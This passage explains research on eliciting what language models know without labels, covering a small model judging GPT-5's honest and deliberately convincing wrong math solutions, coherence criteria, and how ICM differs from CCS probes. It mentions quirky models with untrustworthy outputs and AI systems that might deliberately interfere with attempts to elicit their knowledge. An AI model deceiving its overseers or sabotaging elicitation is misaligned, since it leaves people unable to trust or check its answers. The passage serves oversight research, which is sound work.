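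Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues resembles the problem of judging a more capable system. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems and for solutions that were wrong but convincing, then used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to judge them. The small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. But the honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much solutions to related problems helped the model predict one another. The weak model could therefore help detect errors in mathematics far beyond its ability, though the method might have failed if the false solutions had been consistent across problems.

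*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) uses "coherence" in another sense, to mean giving consistent outputs for inputs that are equivalent for the task, such as two wordings of one question. It presents reducing this kind of inconsistency as a provable way to improve a model. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording is already coherent, so the criterion can't correct that error.

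### Whether the search needs a truth direction

ICM uses only the probabilities of the words "True" and "False", so its success shows that accurate answers can be found without labels even if the middle layers contain no truth direction. The model only has to be able to infer correct labels from other correct labels, by any computation. This requirement may be easier to meet than the need for a truth direction when questions are difficult, since those are the cases where Christiano doubted that knowledge would be simple to decode.

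This isn't evidence against linear representations, because the output layer already defines a direction in the final activation for the choice between "True" and "False". CCS searches for a direction in an unchanged model, whereas ICM keeps the output layer's direction fixed and changes the examples in the prompt, or the model itself, until the answers line up along it.

The difference matters when a model's output is untrustworthy. If every prompt named Bob, a quirky model could easily predict Bob's mistakes from one another, and ICM would presumably return them. A probe in the middle layers could still recover much of the truth. Canavan and colleagues note that their tests don't cover AI systems that deliberately interfere with attempts to elicit what they know. Such a system could interfere directly with a method that relies on its own predictions.
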